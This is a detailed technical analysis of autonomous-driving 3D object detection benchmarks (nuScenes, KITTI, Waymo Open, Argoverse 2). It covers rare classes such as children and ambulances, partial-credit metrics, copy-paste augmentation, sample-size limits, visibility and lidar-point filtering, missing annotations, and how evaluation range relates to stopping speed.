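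Detectors score higher on rare types in Argoverse 2 than in nuScenes. In tests up to 50 metres, CenterPoint averaged 30.2 on the Argoverse 2 "few" classes, CCF 37.6 and the Co-DINO combination 45.3. Ma and colleagues think this is because rare classes have more examples in Argoverse 2. Judging by how the group averages combine, the "few" group appears to have ten of the 26 classes, so it is a broader sample than the six in nuScenes. It seems odd that fusion raised the "many" score by 16.5 points over CenterPoint, compared with about four points on nuScenes.

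The ordinary nuScenes benchmark shows almost none of this. On its ten classes, the Co-DINO combination has an mAP of 73.1, close to the 73.9 of MV2DFusion's best version. Its AP is 89.9 on the merged pedestrian class, but when the types of pedestrian are scored separately, its AP is 89.2 for adults, 63.9 for construction workers, 32.1 for children and 16.1 for police officers.

### Children found and children named

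The gap between adults and children has narrowed but is still very large.

| Detector | Adult AP | Child AP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CMT (camera and lidar, 2023) | 87.7 | 4.7 |
| FOMO-3D | 90.7 | 29.8 |
| CenterPoint fused with Co-DINO | 89.2 | 32.1 |

Distance explains little of the gap between adults and children. Within 30 metres, the Co-DINO combination scores 90.2 on adults and 37.0 on children. It scores only 43.9 even on the half of the children with the most lidar points. A shortage of examples is a more likely cause, since Liu and colleagues count 122 children and 8,870 adults in the training scenes.

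Ma and colleagues suggest that another cause is that a child close to the camera looks much like an adult further away. Lidar could in principle tell them apart, because it measures distance and therefore height. But the lidar detector had an AP of 0.1 on children, so it had evidently not learned to use height for this. The fusion method also uses the camera detector's class label whenever the camera and lidar detectors disagree.

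If a detector boxes a child but labels the box "adult", the scoring program counts a missed child, although a car would probably still brake. A child AP of 32 therefore doesn't mean that the detector fails to notice two children in three. To help separate missed objects from mislabeled ones, Ma and colleagues replaced the camera detector with the annotated boxes and names, which simulates a perfect camera detector, and left the lidar boxes as they were. The "few" score rose from 29.2 to 73.6. Since the method never adds a box that the lidar detector didn't propose, the lidar boxes must already cover most of the rare objects in these scenes. Most of the lost score comes from giving those boxes the wrong name or too little confidence.

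For a vehicle that only has to avoid hitting things, this is much better than the AP suggests. A direct measure of the risk to children would be the share of them that the detector boxes under any pedestrian label at the car's confidence threshold. Similarly, Peri and colleagues point out that an adult is usually pushing a stroller, so detecting the adult may be enough unless the stroller is unattended.

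### Partial credit for the wrong name

Peri and colleagues argue that labelling a child as an adult is a smaller mistake than labelling it as a car or not detecting it at all. They therefore calculate AP at three levels of strictness, based on how far apart two classes are in the nuScenes hierarchy.

Level 0 is ordinary AP. At level 1, the program ignores a detection that lands on an object from a sibling class. Sibling classes, such as adult and child, are in the same branch of the hierarchy. At level 2, it ignores a detection that lands on an object of any other class. Detections that land on nothing are false positives at every level.

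Suppose there is one child in view. These are the penalties under each level:

| Detector's output for the child | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A box labelled "child" | none | none | none |
| A box labelled "adult" | missed child, false adult | missed child | missed child |
| A box labelled "car" | missed child, false car | missed child, false car | missed child |
| No box | missed child | missed child | missed child |

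At level 0, a detector that labels the child as an adult scores worse than one that reports nothing, because it has a false positive as well as a miss. Level 1 removes the false positive, so the two outcomes score the same. The metric ranks labelling the child "adult" above labelling it "car", but it does not achieve its stated aim of ranking a misnamed child above an undetected one.

The Co-DINO combination's AP on children rises from 32.1 at level 0 to 44.7 at level 1. By the definition above, this increase comes from "child" boxes placed on other kinds of pedestrian. Both studies treat such increases as evidence of the reverse mistake, in which detectors find rare objects but label them as a sibling class.

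Their confusion counts are better evidence. For each annotated object, they checked the classes assigned to detections within 2 metres, and found that detectors most often labelled rare pedestrians as adults and emergency vehicles as cars. For strollers, even these counts may exaggerate the confusion, because a correct detection of the adult pushing the stroller can also be within 2 metres.

An ambulance mistaken for a truck is scored like a child mistaken for an adult. Emergency vehicles and trucks are both in the vehicle branch, so level 1 removes the false truck but still counts the emergency vehicle as missed. This leniency is reasonable for avoiding collisions, since a truck label gives the planning software roughly the right size and way of moving. But bicycles are also in the vehicle branch, so an ambulance labelled as a bicycle is scored just as leniently. A stroller labelled as a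 pushable object is not, because the two are in different branches, even though a car should avoid both in much the same way.

The ordering fails when the vehicle has to give way. A vehicle should respond similarly to an adult and a child in the road, but differently to a truck and an ambulance with flashing lights, because it has to give way to the ambulance. Similarity in a hierarchy of names is therefore a poor guide to how serious it is to confuse the two vehicles. This is another reason to score detection separately from classification.

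### Balancing the training data

Developers often try to make up for the scarcity of rare types during training. They show the detector frames containing rare objects more often, which is called class-balanced sampling, and they paste objects and their lidar points from one scene into another. According to Ma and colleagues, combining the two works well for classes with a moderate number of examples, such as bicycles, but does little for strollers and debris.

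In their Chalmers University of Technology master's thesis, *Spatial Distribution Data Augmentations for Long Range LiDAR Object Detection*, Ceder and Enliden (2023) examined how pasting affects each class. They trained CenterPoint on nuScenes without pasting, with pasting throughout, and with pasting switched off near the end of training.

| | No pasting | Pasting throughout | Pasting switched off near the end |
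| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mAP | 48.7 | 49.2 | 53.8 |
| Motorcycle AP | 49.9 | 42.6 | 58.5 |
| Bicycle AP | 19.9 | 15.7 | 30.5 |
| Correct bicycle boxes | 590 | 1,264 | 991 |
| False bicycle boxes | 2,132 | 125,576 | 7,691 |

Pasting bicycles into the training scenes made the detector overestimate how common they are. It found more than twice as many of the 1,824 bicycles in the validation scenes as it did without pasting, but drew about 100 false boxes for each correct one. When the last part of training used unaltered scenes, the detector learned a more realistic frequency and most of the false boxes disappeared.

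Pasting throughout gave a slightly higher mAP but cost motorcycles seven points of AP, a loss that mAP alone would not reveal. Ceder and Enliden also repeated some training runs to see how much results vary by chance. The largest differences between repeated runs were 0.7 points for mAP, 1.4 for motorcycles and 4.1 for bicycles. The drop on motorcycles is therefore real, the drop on bicycles is borderline, and the rise in mAP could easily be chance. With PointPillars, pasting throughout lowered mAP by 4 points and AP on motorcycles by 18.

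Switching off the balancing near the end of training does not always help. When Peri and colleagues tried it with CenterPoint on 18 classes, the "few" score rose from 4.3 to 7.4, but the "many" score fell from 77.1 to 73.8. With PointPillars, scores fell for all three groups.

Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained CenterPoint to detect four extra types (police cars, strollers, pushable or pullable objects, and bicycle racks) from only ten objects each. Retraining the whole network gave an average AP of 12.8 on the new types but cut the average on the ten ordinary classes from 73.3 to 51.4. When they froze the existing network and trained only new output branches, the average AP was 70.8 on the ordinary classes but only 6.7 on the new types.

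Copying also has a limit. The nuScenes training scenes contain 24 police cars, and pasting can show a detector those same cars thousands of times in new places but can't add different ones.

### Rare objects inside a common class

A class with many examples can still contain rare types of object. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at Waymo, 2022) split the vehicle class by size. A detector trained on all the labelled data had an AP of 90.0 on vehicles between 3 and 7 metres long and 60.2 on larger ones. The first group makes up 96% of vehicles, so the 30-point gap lowered the AP for the whole class, the kind of score that is published, by only half a point, to 89.5. Most fire engines and some ambulances are longer than 7 metres.

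Jiang and colleagues wanted to find rare objects without knowing in advance what makes them unusual. They first trained a detector on a fully labelled tenth of the data, then ran it on the rest. The detector internally represents each object it finds as a list of numbers, and a second model, called a normalizing flow, estimated how common each list was. People then labelled the objects with the least common lists, following each object through its whole recording, while software labelled everything else.

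Labelling only about 3% of the remaining objects in this way raised AP on large vehicles from 43.6 to 57.1. At 6%, AP matched that of the detector trained on fully labelled data. Random selection would have been inefficient, since only 2.6% of the objects it picked were large vehicles, compared with about 31% for the rare-example method. Some of the most unusual "objects" were labelling errors, so the method also helps to find these.

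The study separates rare objects from hard ones. A detector does badly on a rare object because it has seen few like it, which more examples can fix. More examples will not help much with a hard object, such as one with five lidar points, because the data are ambiguous. When Jiang and colleagues selected the objects that their detector had got most wrong, AP on large vehicles was 34.1, no better than the 35.5 from random selection. Many of the errors were probably on hard objects.

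Size is easy to measure after annotation, so a benchmark could report AP by vehicle length without new labels. The annotations have no field for other kinds of rarity, such as a pedestrian in a Halloween costume, so a benchmark would need a method like this one to find such cases.

### How much a few vehicles can show

The scores on rare types depend on very few objects, and a short calculation shows how much that matters. Suppose a detector misses a share p of all ambulances, and a test contains n ambulances whose results are independent of each other. The chance that it misses none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

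(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds for large n because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. If a detector finds all of 300 independent ambulances, its miss rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. To show a miss rate below 0.1% with the same confidence, it would have to find all of 3,000.

Liu and colleagues found that the 49 ambulance annotations in nuScenes show just two ambulances, one in the training scenes and one in the validation scenes, so the annotations are not independent. This formula treats them as if they were, and would give an upper bound of about 6% if a detector found all 49.

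Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. Let N be the number of boxes, m the number per vehicle, and ρ the correlation between results on two boxes of the same vehicle. The correlation multiplies the variance of the measured miss rate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, so the boxes carry as much information as

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 49 boxes on two ambulances, m is 24.5 on average.

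| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Upper bound on the miss rate if the detector finds all 49 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 49 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 14.6 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 54% |
| 1 | 2 | 78% |

The bounds between the two extremes are approximate. The true correlation is probably high but below 1, since distance and viewing angle change as the vehicles move. We can't estimate the correlation from a perfect result, because the results don't vary between boxes. Only one of the two ambulances is also in the validation scenes. If all boxes on it gave the same result, the upper bound would be 95%, which is too high to rule out much.

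The same problem affects the comparison between the leading methods. The six rare classes have 77 distinct objects in the validation scenes, and 40 of those are debris. The Co-DINO combination leads FOMO-3D by 1.6 points on the "few" group, but a single police officer or police car could change the AP of its class by ten points, which would shift the group's average by 1.7. The order of the two methods is therefore uncertain. The rise from 3.5 to almost 30 since 2022 is much more certain, because it is far larger and a similar method also helped on Argoverse 2.

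Breaking the results down by distance makes them even less reliable. The Co-DINO combination has an AP on emergency vehicles of 43.1 within 30 metres and 0.2 beyond that. The drop may reflect a serious failure at longer distances, but the validation scenes contain only two police cars and one ambulance, so it could also come from one vehicle that was hard to recognise.

Better tests are feasible for some types. The nuScenes training and validation scenes contain 141 children, 63 strollers, 26 police cars, 18 wheelchairs and two ambulances in 4.7 hours of driving. At those rates, a test with 300 distinct objects of one type would need about 10 hours of annotated driving for children, 22 for strollers, 54 for police cars, 79 for wheelchairs and 700 for ambulances. The last figure is very rough because it extrapolates from two vehicles. The 300 objects would also have to vary enough to count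 as independent. Ambulances from one city's fleet may have the same shape and paint, so a detector that recognises one is likely to recognise the rest.

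## How hidden and partly visible objects are filtered

A visibility filter works frame by frame and affects every type of object, whereas a class list removes whole types from a test. The same pedestrian can therefore count towards a score in one keyframe, be excluded while hidden behind a parked van, and count again half a second later. Some benchmarks base visibility on the camera image and others on the number of lidar points, so they favour different kinds of detector.

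### What each benchmark requires

KITTI judges visibility from the image. Its official page, cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, defines three levels of difficulty:

| Level | Minimum box height | Maximum occlusion | Maximum truncation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 40 pixels | fully visible | 15% |
| Moderate | 25 pixels | partly occluded | 30% |
| Hard | 25 pixels | difficult to see | 50% |

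Occlusion means that something in front hides part of the object, and truncation is the share of the object that lies outside the image. The limits on both loosen from easy to moderate to hard, so the moderate level includes every easy object and the hard level includes every object in the other two. The leaderboard ranks detectors by their moderate results.

KITTI also has "don't care" areas, which contain objects that the annotators did not box individually. Detections in these areas or below the minimum height do not count as false positives. Until April 2017, however, the scoring program applied the height limit only to the annotations, so a detector that correctly boxed a car 30 pixels high got a false positive for it at the easy level.

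nuScenes counts sensor returns instead, with the minimum of one lidar or radar point mentioned earlier. The annotations also record how much of each object is visible in the six camera images, in four bands: 0–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% and 80–100%. The headline score does not use the bands, so a pedestrian who is 30% visible counts as much as one in full view.

Waymo Open counts only lidar points and does not score boxes that contain none. It divides the rest into two levels. LEVEL_1 objects have more than five points. LEVEL_2 objects have one to five, or are marked LEVEL_2 in the released data. The LEVEL_2 score covers both groups, as KITTI's hard level does, and determines the ranking. Waymo's 2020 challenge already used the same rules.

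Argoverse 2's dataset guide, *Sensor Dataset*, confirms the location-based limit described earlier and shows that every box comes with a count of the lidar points inside it. Argoverse's description of the scoring gives no minimum count, so finding out whether one applies requires checking the scoring program.

A few example boxes from the Argoverse guide show what a point count measures. The last column shows the result of applying Waymo's five-point limit to them.

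| Object | Distance | Lidar points | Level by Waymo's count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truck | 27 m | 1,130 | LEVEL_1 |
| Truck cab | 139 m | 18 | LEVEL_1 |
| Stroller | 36 m | 13 | LEVEL_1 |
| Wheeled device | 20 m | 7 | LEVEL_1 |
| Bollard | 34 m | 5 | LEVEL_2 |

The number of lidar points on an object depends on its size and distance as well as on what stands in front of it. A bollard in plain view can have fewer points than a lorry that is mostly hidden. The number also depends on the lidar, so the same pedestrian could be LEVEL_1 for one car and LEVEL_2 for another whose lidar has fewer beams. LEVEL_2 results therefore only roughly indicate how well a detector finds occluded objects.

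### Three stages at which an object can drop out

People call all of these rules filtering, but they apply at different stages and have different consequences.

| Stage | Example | Effect of missing the object | How to reverse it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotation | Argoverse 2 annotators skipped objects more than five metres from the driveable area | none | draw new boxes |
| Scoring | Waymo leaves out boxes without lidar points | none | change the scoring program |
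| Training | a developer leaves partly hidden objects out of the training data | lowers the score | retrain the detector |

The training library mmdet3d can skip nuScenes boxes that contain no lidar points. A developer of a camera detector might also leave out everything in the lowest visibility band, because an image of a person who is less than 40% visible mostly shows whatever is in front of them. Either choice gives the detector fewer examples of hidden people to train on. The test still includes every hidden person with a lidar or radar return, so any resulting loss of accuracy can show up in the score. Missing an object that was excluded during annotation or scoring does not affect the score.

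Published descriptions of nuScenes don't make it entirely clear whether the dataset's team or the scoring program does most of the filtering. Fong and colleagues write that the team discarded boxes without lidar or radar points, which would leave the scoring program nothing to remove. But *Far3Det* (2022), a study of distant objects, found that 15.6% of the annotated objects in nuScenes have no lidar points. Some of these objects may have radar points, but probably not most, because radar data is so sparse.

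Caesar and colleagues write that annotators boxed objects "continuously throughout each scene" if at least one lidar or radar point covered them. Perhaps one such point was enough for an object to keep its boxes in frames where it had none. That would fit with *Far3Det*, which says that annotators interpolated boxes for hidden objects from their positions in earlier and later frames. For distant objects without lidar returns, they relied on the camera images.

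*Far3Det* made its test stricter by putting some of the boxes without lidar points back into the ground truth, on the grounds that detecting these objects is crucial for safety. It could do this only because the boxes already existed. A child standing eight metres from the road in an Argoverse 2 recording has no box, so someone would have to annotate the child before a stricter test could include them.

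### When the sensor decides what the sensor should have seen

Removing objects that have no lidar points makes a benchmark circular as a test of lidar, because the score then does not measure how often the lidar fails to record an object.

Suppose 100 pedestrians are within range of a car. The lidar returns at least one point from 85 of them and none from the other 15, a split close to the one in *Far3Det*. Radar returns nothing from those 15 either, but five of them are in view of a camera. One detector uses only lidar and finds 80 of the 85. The other combines camera and lidar data and finds 78 of the 85, plus four of the five that only the camera can see. Each detector also draws five boxes where there is nobody.

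| | Lidar detector | Camera-lidar detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall, 85 pedestrians with lidar points | 94.1% | 91.8% |
| Recall, 90 pedestrians that some sensor recorded | 88.9% | 91.1% |
| Recall, all 100 pedestrians | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| Precision with the filter | 94.1% | 89.7% |
| Precision without the filter | 94.1% | 94.3% |

The lidar detector scores higher on both recall and precision when the filter is applied, but the camera-lidar detector scores higher on both when it is not. With the filter, the camera-lidar detector gets no credit for finding the four people whom the lidar missed, and its boxes on them count as false positives, as happens in nuScenes.

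In general, if the filter removes a share z of the objects,

recall on all objects = (1 − z) × recall on scored objects + z × recall on removed objects

The published result includes only the recall on the filtered set. Here the filter removes 15 of the 100 pedestrians (z = 0.15), so a detector with 94.1% recall on the filtered set could have anywhere from 80% to 95% recall on all the pedestrians, depending on how many of those 15 it finds.

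A worse sensor can raise the score. Suppose a manufacturer fits a cheaper lidar that gets no return from 30 of the 100 people, instead of 15. The 15 it newly loses were the faintest of the original 85, and the lidar detector had found 12 of them. The detector now finds 68 of the remaining 70, so its filtered recall rises from 94.1% to 97.1% while the number of people it finds falls from 80 to 68. This can happen when a company applies the same rule to data from its own cars to compare two sets of sensors, but not on a leaderboard where everyone uses the same recordings.

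The assumption that a camera can see a third of the removed pedestrians also comes from *Far3Det*, which classed about a third of the objects without lidar points as unoccluded. These unoccluded objects make up 5.4% of all annotated objects. A third is probably too high for pedestrians close to the car. Many of the unoccluded objects were too far away to return a lidar pulse, and the nuScenes distance limit would exclude a lot of them. The study also counted an object as occluded only if its box overlapped heavily in the image with another box at least five metres in front of it, or if there were lidar points at least ten metres in front of it. Under this definition, a person standing two metres behind a parked car could count as unoccluded.

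### What a detector can fairly be asked to find

The argument for these filters is that a detector cannot find an object that left no trace in its data. If a van hides a pedestrian from every sensor, the detector can only guess where the pedestrian is. A benchmark that rewarded such guesses would encourage detectors to predict pedestrians behind parked vans, and a car that acted on those predictions would often brake unnecessarily.

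The annotations of hidden people are also less reliable. Annotators can look at later frames to see where someone came out, which a moving car can't do, but they still have to estimate the path in between. Suppose a person disappears behind a van for two seconds and reappears 2.8 metres further on. Interpolation places the person 1.4 metres along after one second. If the person stood still for that second and then hurried, the box is 1.4 metres off, and a detector that reported the true position would fail at the nuScenes match limits of 0.5 and 1 metre.

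This argument is convincing for people whom no sensor has recorded. A careful driver slows down next to parked vehicles without knowing whether anyone is behind them. An automated car can do the same if its planning software treats the space behind a van as possibly occupied. That ability needs its own test because a list of bounding boxes cannot measure it.

When a person has no lidar points in one frame, the camera may still show their head, or the lidar may have recorded their whole body a second earlier. A detector with access to earlier frames could use the person's last position and speed to estimate where they are now. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second moves about 0.7 metres during half a second out of sight, so the estimate should still be useful.

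The benchmarks differ in how much past sensor data they allow. nuScenes limits detection entries to the previous half second, but lets tracking entries use everything since the start of the scene. Waymo's detection challenge allows all data up to the moment being scored, so a detector could use earlier frames to infer the presence of someone who walked behind a van three seconds ago. However, reporting that person would not improve its score until the lidar had a return from them again.

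A fairer rule would include an object if any of the car's sensors recorded it during the period whose data the detector may use, and ignore all other objects. In the example with 100 pedestrians, the test would then include at least 90.

The reverse bias, against camera-only detectors, also limits recall. If three of the 85 pedestrians in the example were not visible in any image, even a perfect camera detector could not exceed 96.5% recall. Similarly, according to cvlibs, people did not recognise about 2% of the boxes provided for KITTI's hard level, which limits recall to 98%. This is one reason the leaderboard gives the hard results only for reference.

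*2D vs. 3D LiDAR-based Person Detection on Mobile Robots* (2021) compares detectors that use a full 3D lidar with ones that use a cheaper lidar scanning a single flat plane, and scores each detector twice. In the default test, a person counts if the 3D lidar returned at least ten points. In the second test, a person counts if the 2D lidar returned at least five points within half a metre of the box's centre. Comparing the two results helps show whether a detector scores poorly because of its method or because of its sensor.

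Neither set includes a person whom both lidars missed, so the two scores do not measure how many people a robot would fail to notice. Waymo Open's labels could help. According to *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which introduced the dataset, annotators separately boxed every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist they found in the lidar data and in the camera images. Comparing the lidar and camera labels would show how many people appear in an image but not in the lidar data. It would not give their exact positions, because the camera boxes are two-dimensional.

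### Results by level of difficulty

KITTI's leaderboard shows how much a detector's results can depend on visibility. These are average precisions for cars, scored on boxes in the image:

| Detector | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViKIENet | 98.63 | 98.06 | 93.21 |
| UDeerPEP | 98.42 | 97.57 | 95.08 |
| SIENet | 96.02 | 94.97 | 92.40 |
| MVRA + I-FRCNN+ | 95.87 | 94.98 | 82.52 |

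SIENet and MVRA + I-FRCNN+ score almost the same in the official ranking and on easy cars, but they are almost ten points apart at the hard level, which includes heavily hidden cars. ViKIENet leads the official ranking, but UDeerPEP scores higher at the hard level.

The gap on heavily hidden cars must be larger than the table shows, because the hard level also includes all the easier cars. If a third of the cars were new at that level, a ten-point difference overall would mean a difference of roughly 30 points among those new cars. Occlusion is unlikely to be the only cause, since the hard level also includes cars up to half outside the image. The minimum height is the same as at the moderate level, so size does not explain the gap.

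A benchmark could separate these causes by reporting results for one factor at a time, and nuScenes has the labels to do this. For pedestrians at similar distances, recall in each visibility band would show how quickly a detector gets worse as more of the pedestrian is hidden. Researchers can already compute this on the validation scenes, where the annotations are public.

### Objects that the annotators missed

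These filters act only on boxes that annotators have drawn. Partly hidden objects are easy to overlook, so the ground truth can be missing some of the cases that a visibility breakdown is meant to measure.

Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, looked for missing labels in a public dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft. They searched the 46 validation scenes by hand and found labelling errors in 32, with too many missing boxes to count them all. Some of the missing vehicles were moving and within 20 metres of the car that recorded the data.

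They also built a tool, Fixy, to find missing objects automatically. It runs a lidar detector on the recording, links the detector's boxes from frame to frame, and sets aside any sequence that overlaps a human label. It then ranks the remaining sequences by how typical their sizes and speeds are, using the existing labels as a guide. For a truck that the detector boxed in two successive frames, the likelihoods might be 0.37 and 0.39 for the two volumes and 0.21 for the speed. The score is the average of their logarithms:

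(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = −1.17

A higher score means the sequence looks more like a real object. The researchers checked up to ten top-ranked candidates per scene in the Lyft data, and 69% were objects the annotators had missed.

A full manual check of a 15-second scene from the Fixy developers' own organisation found 24 objects that had never been labelled, 18 of which Fixy had found. One missing object in the internal data was a motorcycle close to the car. Other vehicles hid it for all but a fraction of a second, and both the labelling company and the first internal audit missed it. nuScenes has two keyframes a second, so an object visible for less than a second appears in at most two of them.

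Annotators seem to miss objects completely more often than they skip frames of objects they have labelled. Kang and colleagues found only one case in which a labelled object lacked a box in a single frame. Checking labelled tracks for gaps will therefore not find most of the missing objects.

*LMD* (2023) used lidar detections in a similar way to find annotation errors in KITTI. Of 100 proposed boxes, 92 were real errors with one detector and 97 with another, compared with 20 and 27 when the boxes were chosen at random. Nearly all the confirmed errors involved cars. On nuScenes, only 13 of 49 proposed errors for cars were real with one of the detectors, which suggests that nuScenes annotations are more complete than KITTI's.

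Both methods can find a car that the annotators overlooked. But because they start from lidar detections, they leave out any pedestrian from whom the lidar got no return, as the point filters do.

People checking camera images can find some of those. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), a manual check of 1,497 KITTI images found 228 pedestrians with no box, about one for every seven images, and another 156 with inaccurate boxes. The evidence for Waymo is thinner. *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* (2022) reviewed 12% of a set of 10,000 images. The box totals before and after the review differ by 1,053, or about 4% of the boxes expected in 1,200 images. This is a net figure, so it understates the number of changes if the reviewers both added and deleted boxes.

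*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest check of KITTI, in which people annotated all 7,481 training images again. Annotators first marked every possible object with a point, and later annotators saw these points and added missing ones. Others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people then voted on the type of each object. The number of labelled objects rose 60%, from 39,597 to 63,348.

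The new annotators also labelled the "don't care" areas, which KITTI had left unlabelled on purpose, so most of the boxes they added do not correct oversights in the usual sense. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels high whose type was clear to most voters, the number of missing boxes fell from 22,710 to 961, or 2.4% of KITTI's original boxes. KITTI's easy level therefore looks fairly complete. The gaps are mainly among small, hidden and ambiguous objects, and the new annotations still miss about 12% of the objects experts could see in a sample of 600 images.

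They then scored several image detectors against both sets of labels, using stricter overlap rules than KITTI's own:

| Detector | AP on the original labels | AP on the new labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RT-DETR-L | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 |

Unlike the first three detectors, Grounding DINO, a vision-language model, had not trained on KITTI's original labels. It rose from last place in this group to first, probably because many of its apparent false alarms were real objects that had no box. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that rankings stayed largely stable across the four datasets they studied, but the leader changed on KITTI.

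The new objects don't fully explain the drop for the other three. If RT-DETR-L had missed them all and done as well as before on the rest, its score would have fallen to roughly 49, but it fell to 27. The new boxes also fit differently from the originals, 18% of which the study classed as misaligned. Its score averages over overlap requirements of up to 95%, so a detector that had learned KITTI's way of drawing boxes would lose points even on objects it found.

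A missing box can be worse for training than a filtered one, because the detector may treat an unlabelled pedestrian as background, as it may with unlabelled ambulances in nuScenes. Detectors trained on KITTI may have learned not to report small and half-hidden objects for this reason, although the study did not test this directly.

### A child between parked cars

Suppose a car is driving at 30 km/h past a row of parked vehicles, and a child walks out between two of them. The child is tall enough in the image to pass KITTI's height limits, and radar returns nothing. This is how each benchmark would treat the child in the last second and a half before the whole body is in view:

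| Time before full view | What the sensors record | KITTI | nuScenes | Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 s | nothing | no box | dropped if boxed | not scored |
| 1.0 s | top of the head, camera only | hard level at most | dropped if boxed | not scored |
| 0.5 s | head and one shoulder, four lidar points | hard level | scored | LEVEL_2 |
| 0 s | whole body, 40 lidar points | easy level | scored | LEVEL_1 |

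Detecting a person about to enter the road is most useful a second before they are fully visible, when the camera first captures evidence of them. nuScenes would count that detection as a false positive. KITTI's official ranking would not reward it either, because it excludes objects that are difficult to see.

Half a second later, nuScenes scores the child, but that keyframe adds little to the overall score. If the child stays in view for ten more seconds, about 20 more keyframes follow. A detector that reacts half a second late misses one box in 21 and still has a recall of 95% on this child. At 30 km/h, the car travels 4.2 metres in that half second, which is about its braking distance on a dry road.

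Recall over all frames is therefore a poor measure of how quickly a detector reacts. A direct measure would be the delay between the first frame in which any sensor recorded part of the child and the first frame in which the detector boxed the child. Keyframes half a second apart are too coarse for this. Waymo Open and Argoverse 2 have labels for ten frames a second, so they could be used to measure the delay to the nearest tenth of a second, if the annotators had boxed the child from the first frame that showed any part of it.

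## How distance limits set the speeds a test is relevant to

A benchmark's distance limit indirectly limits the speeds its scores are relevant to, because a car's stopping distance grows faster than its speed. If a benchmark only scores objects within 50 metres of the vehicle, a high score is informative about driving at city speeds but much less so about driving at 120 km/h.

### Where each test ends

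The nuScenes limits depend on the class. d3d, an independent programming library for driving datasets, copies them from the benchmark's 2019 settings:

| Scored classes | Evaluation range |
| --- | --- |
| Car, truck, bus, trailer, construction vehicle | 50 m |
| Pedestrian, motorcycle, bicycle | 40 m |
| Traffic cone, barrier | 30 m |

*Far3Det* lists the same limits for six of the ten classes, and presumes that small objects have shorter limits because lidar may return no points from them at a distance. This is a reasonable way to keep a comparison of detectors fair, but a car needs the same distance to stop for a pedestrian as for a bus.

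Waymo reports results in three bands: under 35 metres, 35 to 50 metres, and 50 metres or more. The last band has no stated upper limit, but in practice it ends at about 75 metres. According to *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Waymo cut the main lidar's data at that distance before release, and the lidar annotations cover the same radius. Argoverse scores detections out to 150 metres.

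The minimum box height in KITTI, 25 pixels, works like a distance limit, although the benchmark sets none in metres. KITTI's camera has a focal length of about 720 pixels, so a car 1.5 metres tall falls below the minimum at about 43 metres, and an adult at about 50 metres.

Descriptions of datasets often mix up how far the sensors record, how far out annotators drew boxes, and how far out the benchmark scores detections. *An Empirical Analysis of Range for 3D Object Detection* (Peri, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives 50 metres as the annotation range of nuScenes, while Ghilotti and colleagues give its "effective range" as 100 metres. The 50-metre figure is the evaluation range for vehicles. The boxes continue well beyond it, and anyone with the dataset can score detectors on them. In Waymo Open, the lidar data and the 3D boxes stop at the same distance, so a longer-range test would need new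 data. TruckDrive has lidar data and 3D boxes to 400 metres, but its published 3D detection results by distance stop at 250 metres.

Objects beyond the limit do not create the false alarms that dropped classes do, as long as the detector's boxes are cut off at the same distance. d3d applies this cutoff before it writes a nuScenes submission. False positives can still occur near the limit. If a car is 52 metres away and a camera detector places it at 48, the test includes the detection but not the car, so the detection counts as a false positive.

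### The speed that a range allows

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v when an obstacle comes within range. The system takes t seconds to detect the obstacle, decide to stop and apply the brakes, and the car covers vt metres in that time. It then slows at a constant rate a. Braking takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a) metres. The stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

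Solving for v gives the highest speed at which the car can stop within a distance d:

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad)

A vehicle that reacts in one second and brakes at 5 m/s² can stop within 50 metres from speeds up to v = −5 + √(25 + 500) = 17.9 m/s, or 64 km/h. That braking is firm, but an emergency stop on a dry road can reach about 8 m/s². The table compares three sets of illustrative assumptions.

| Range | Emergency stop, dry road (0.5 s, 8 m/s²) | Firm braking (1 s, 5 m/s²) | Wet road or loaded truck (1 s, 3.5 m/s²) |
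| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 m | 66 km/h | 47 km/h | 41 km/h |
| 40 m | 78 km/h | 56 km/h | 49 km/h |
| 50 m | 88 km/h | 64 km/h | 56 km/h |
| 75 m | 111 km/h | 82 km/h | 71 km/h |
| 150 m | 163 km/h | 123 km/h | 105 km/h |

At 120 km/h, the same assumptions give stopping distances of 86, 144 and 192 metres. Ghilotti and colleagues give a stopping distance of more than 150 to 200 metres for a fully loaded truck, which corresponds to braking at 3.3 to 4.8 m/s² after a one-second reaction. Each extra second of reaction time adds 33 metres at this speed. With firm braking, increasing the reaction time from one second to two lowers the highest speed at which a vehicle can stop within 50 metres from 64 to 52 km/h.

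*Far3Det* gives a more optimistic stopping distance of 60 metres for a car at 60 mph (97 km/h). That corresponds to braking at 6 m/s² with no reaction time. Adding one second of reaction time increases the distance to about 87 metres, which strengthens the study's case for testing at longer range.

These speeds are upper limits, because they assume the detector finds the obstacle as soon as it comes within range. A score pooled over 0 to 50 metres doesn't show whether that assumption holds. If a detector finds cars reliably only within 35 metres, the upper limit under firm braking is 52 km/h, even if the detector's average precision over the whole range is high.

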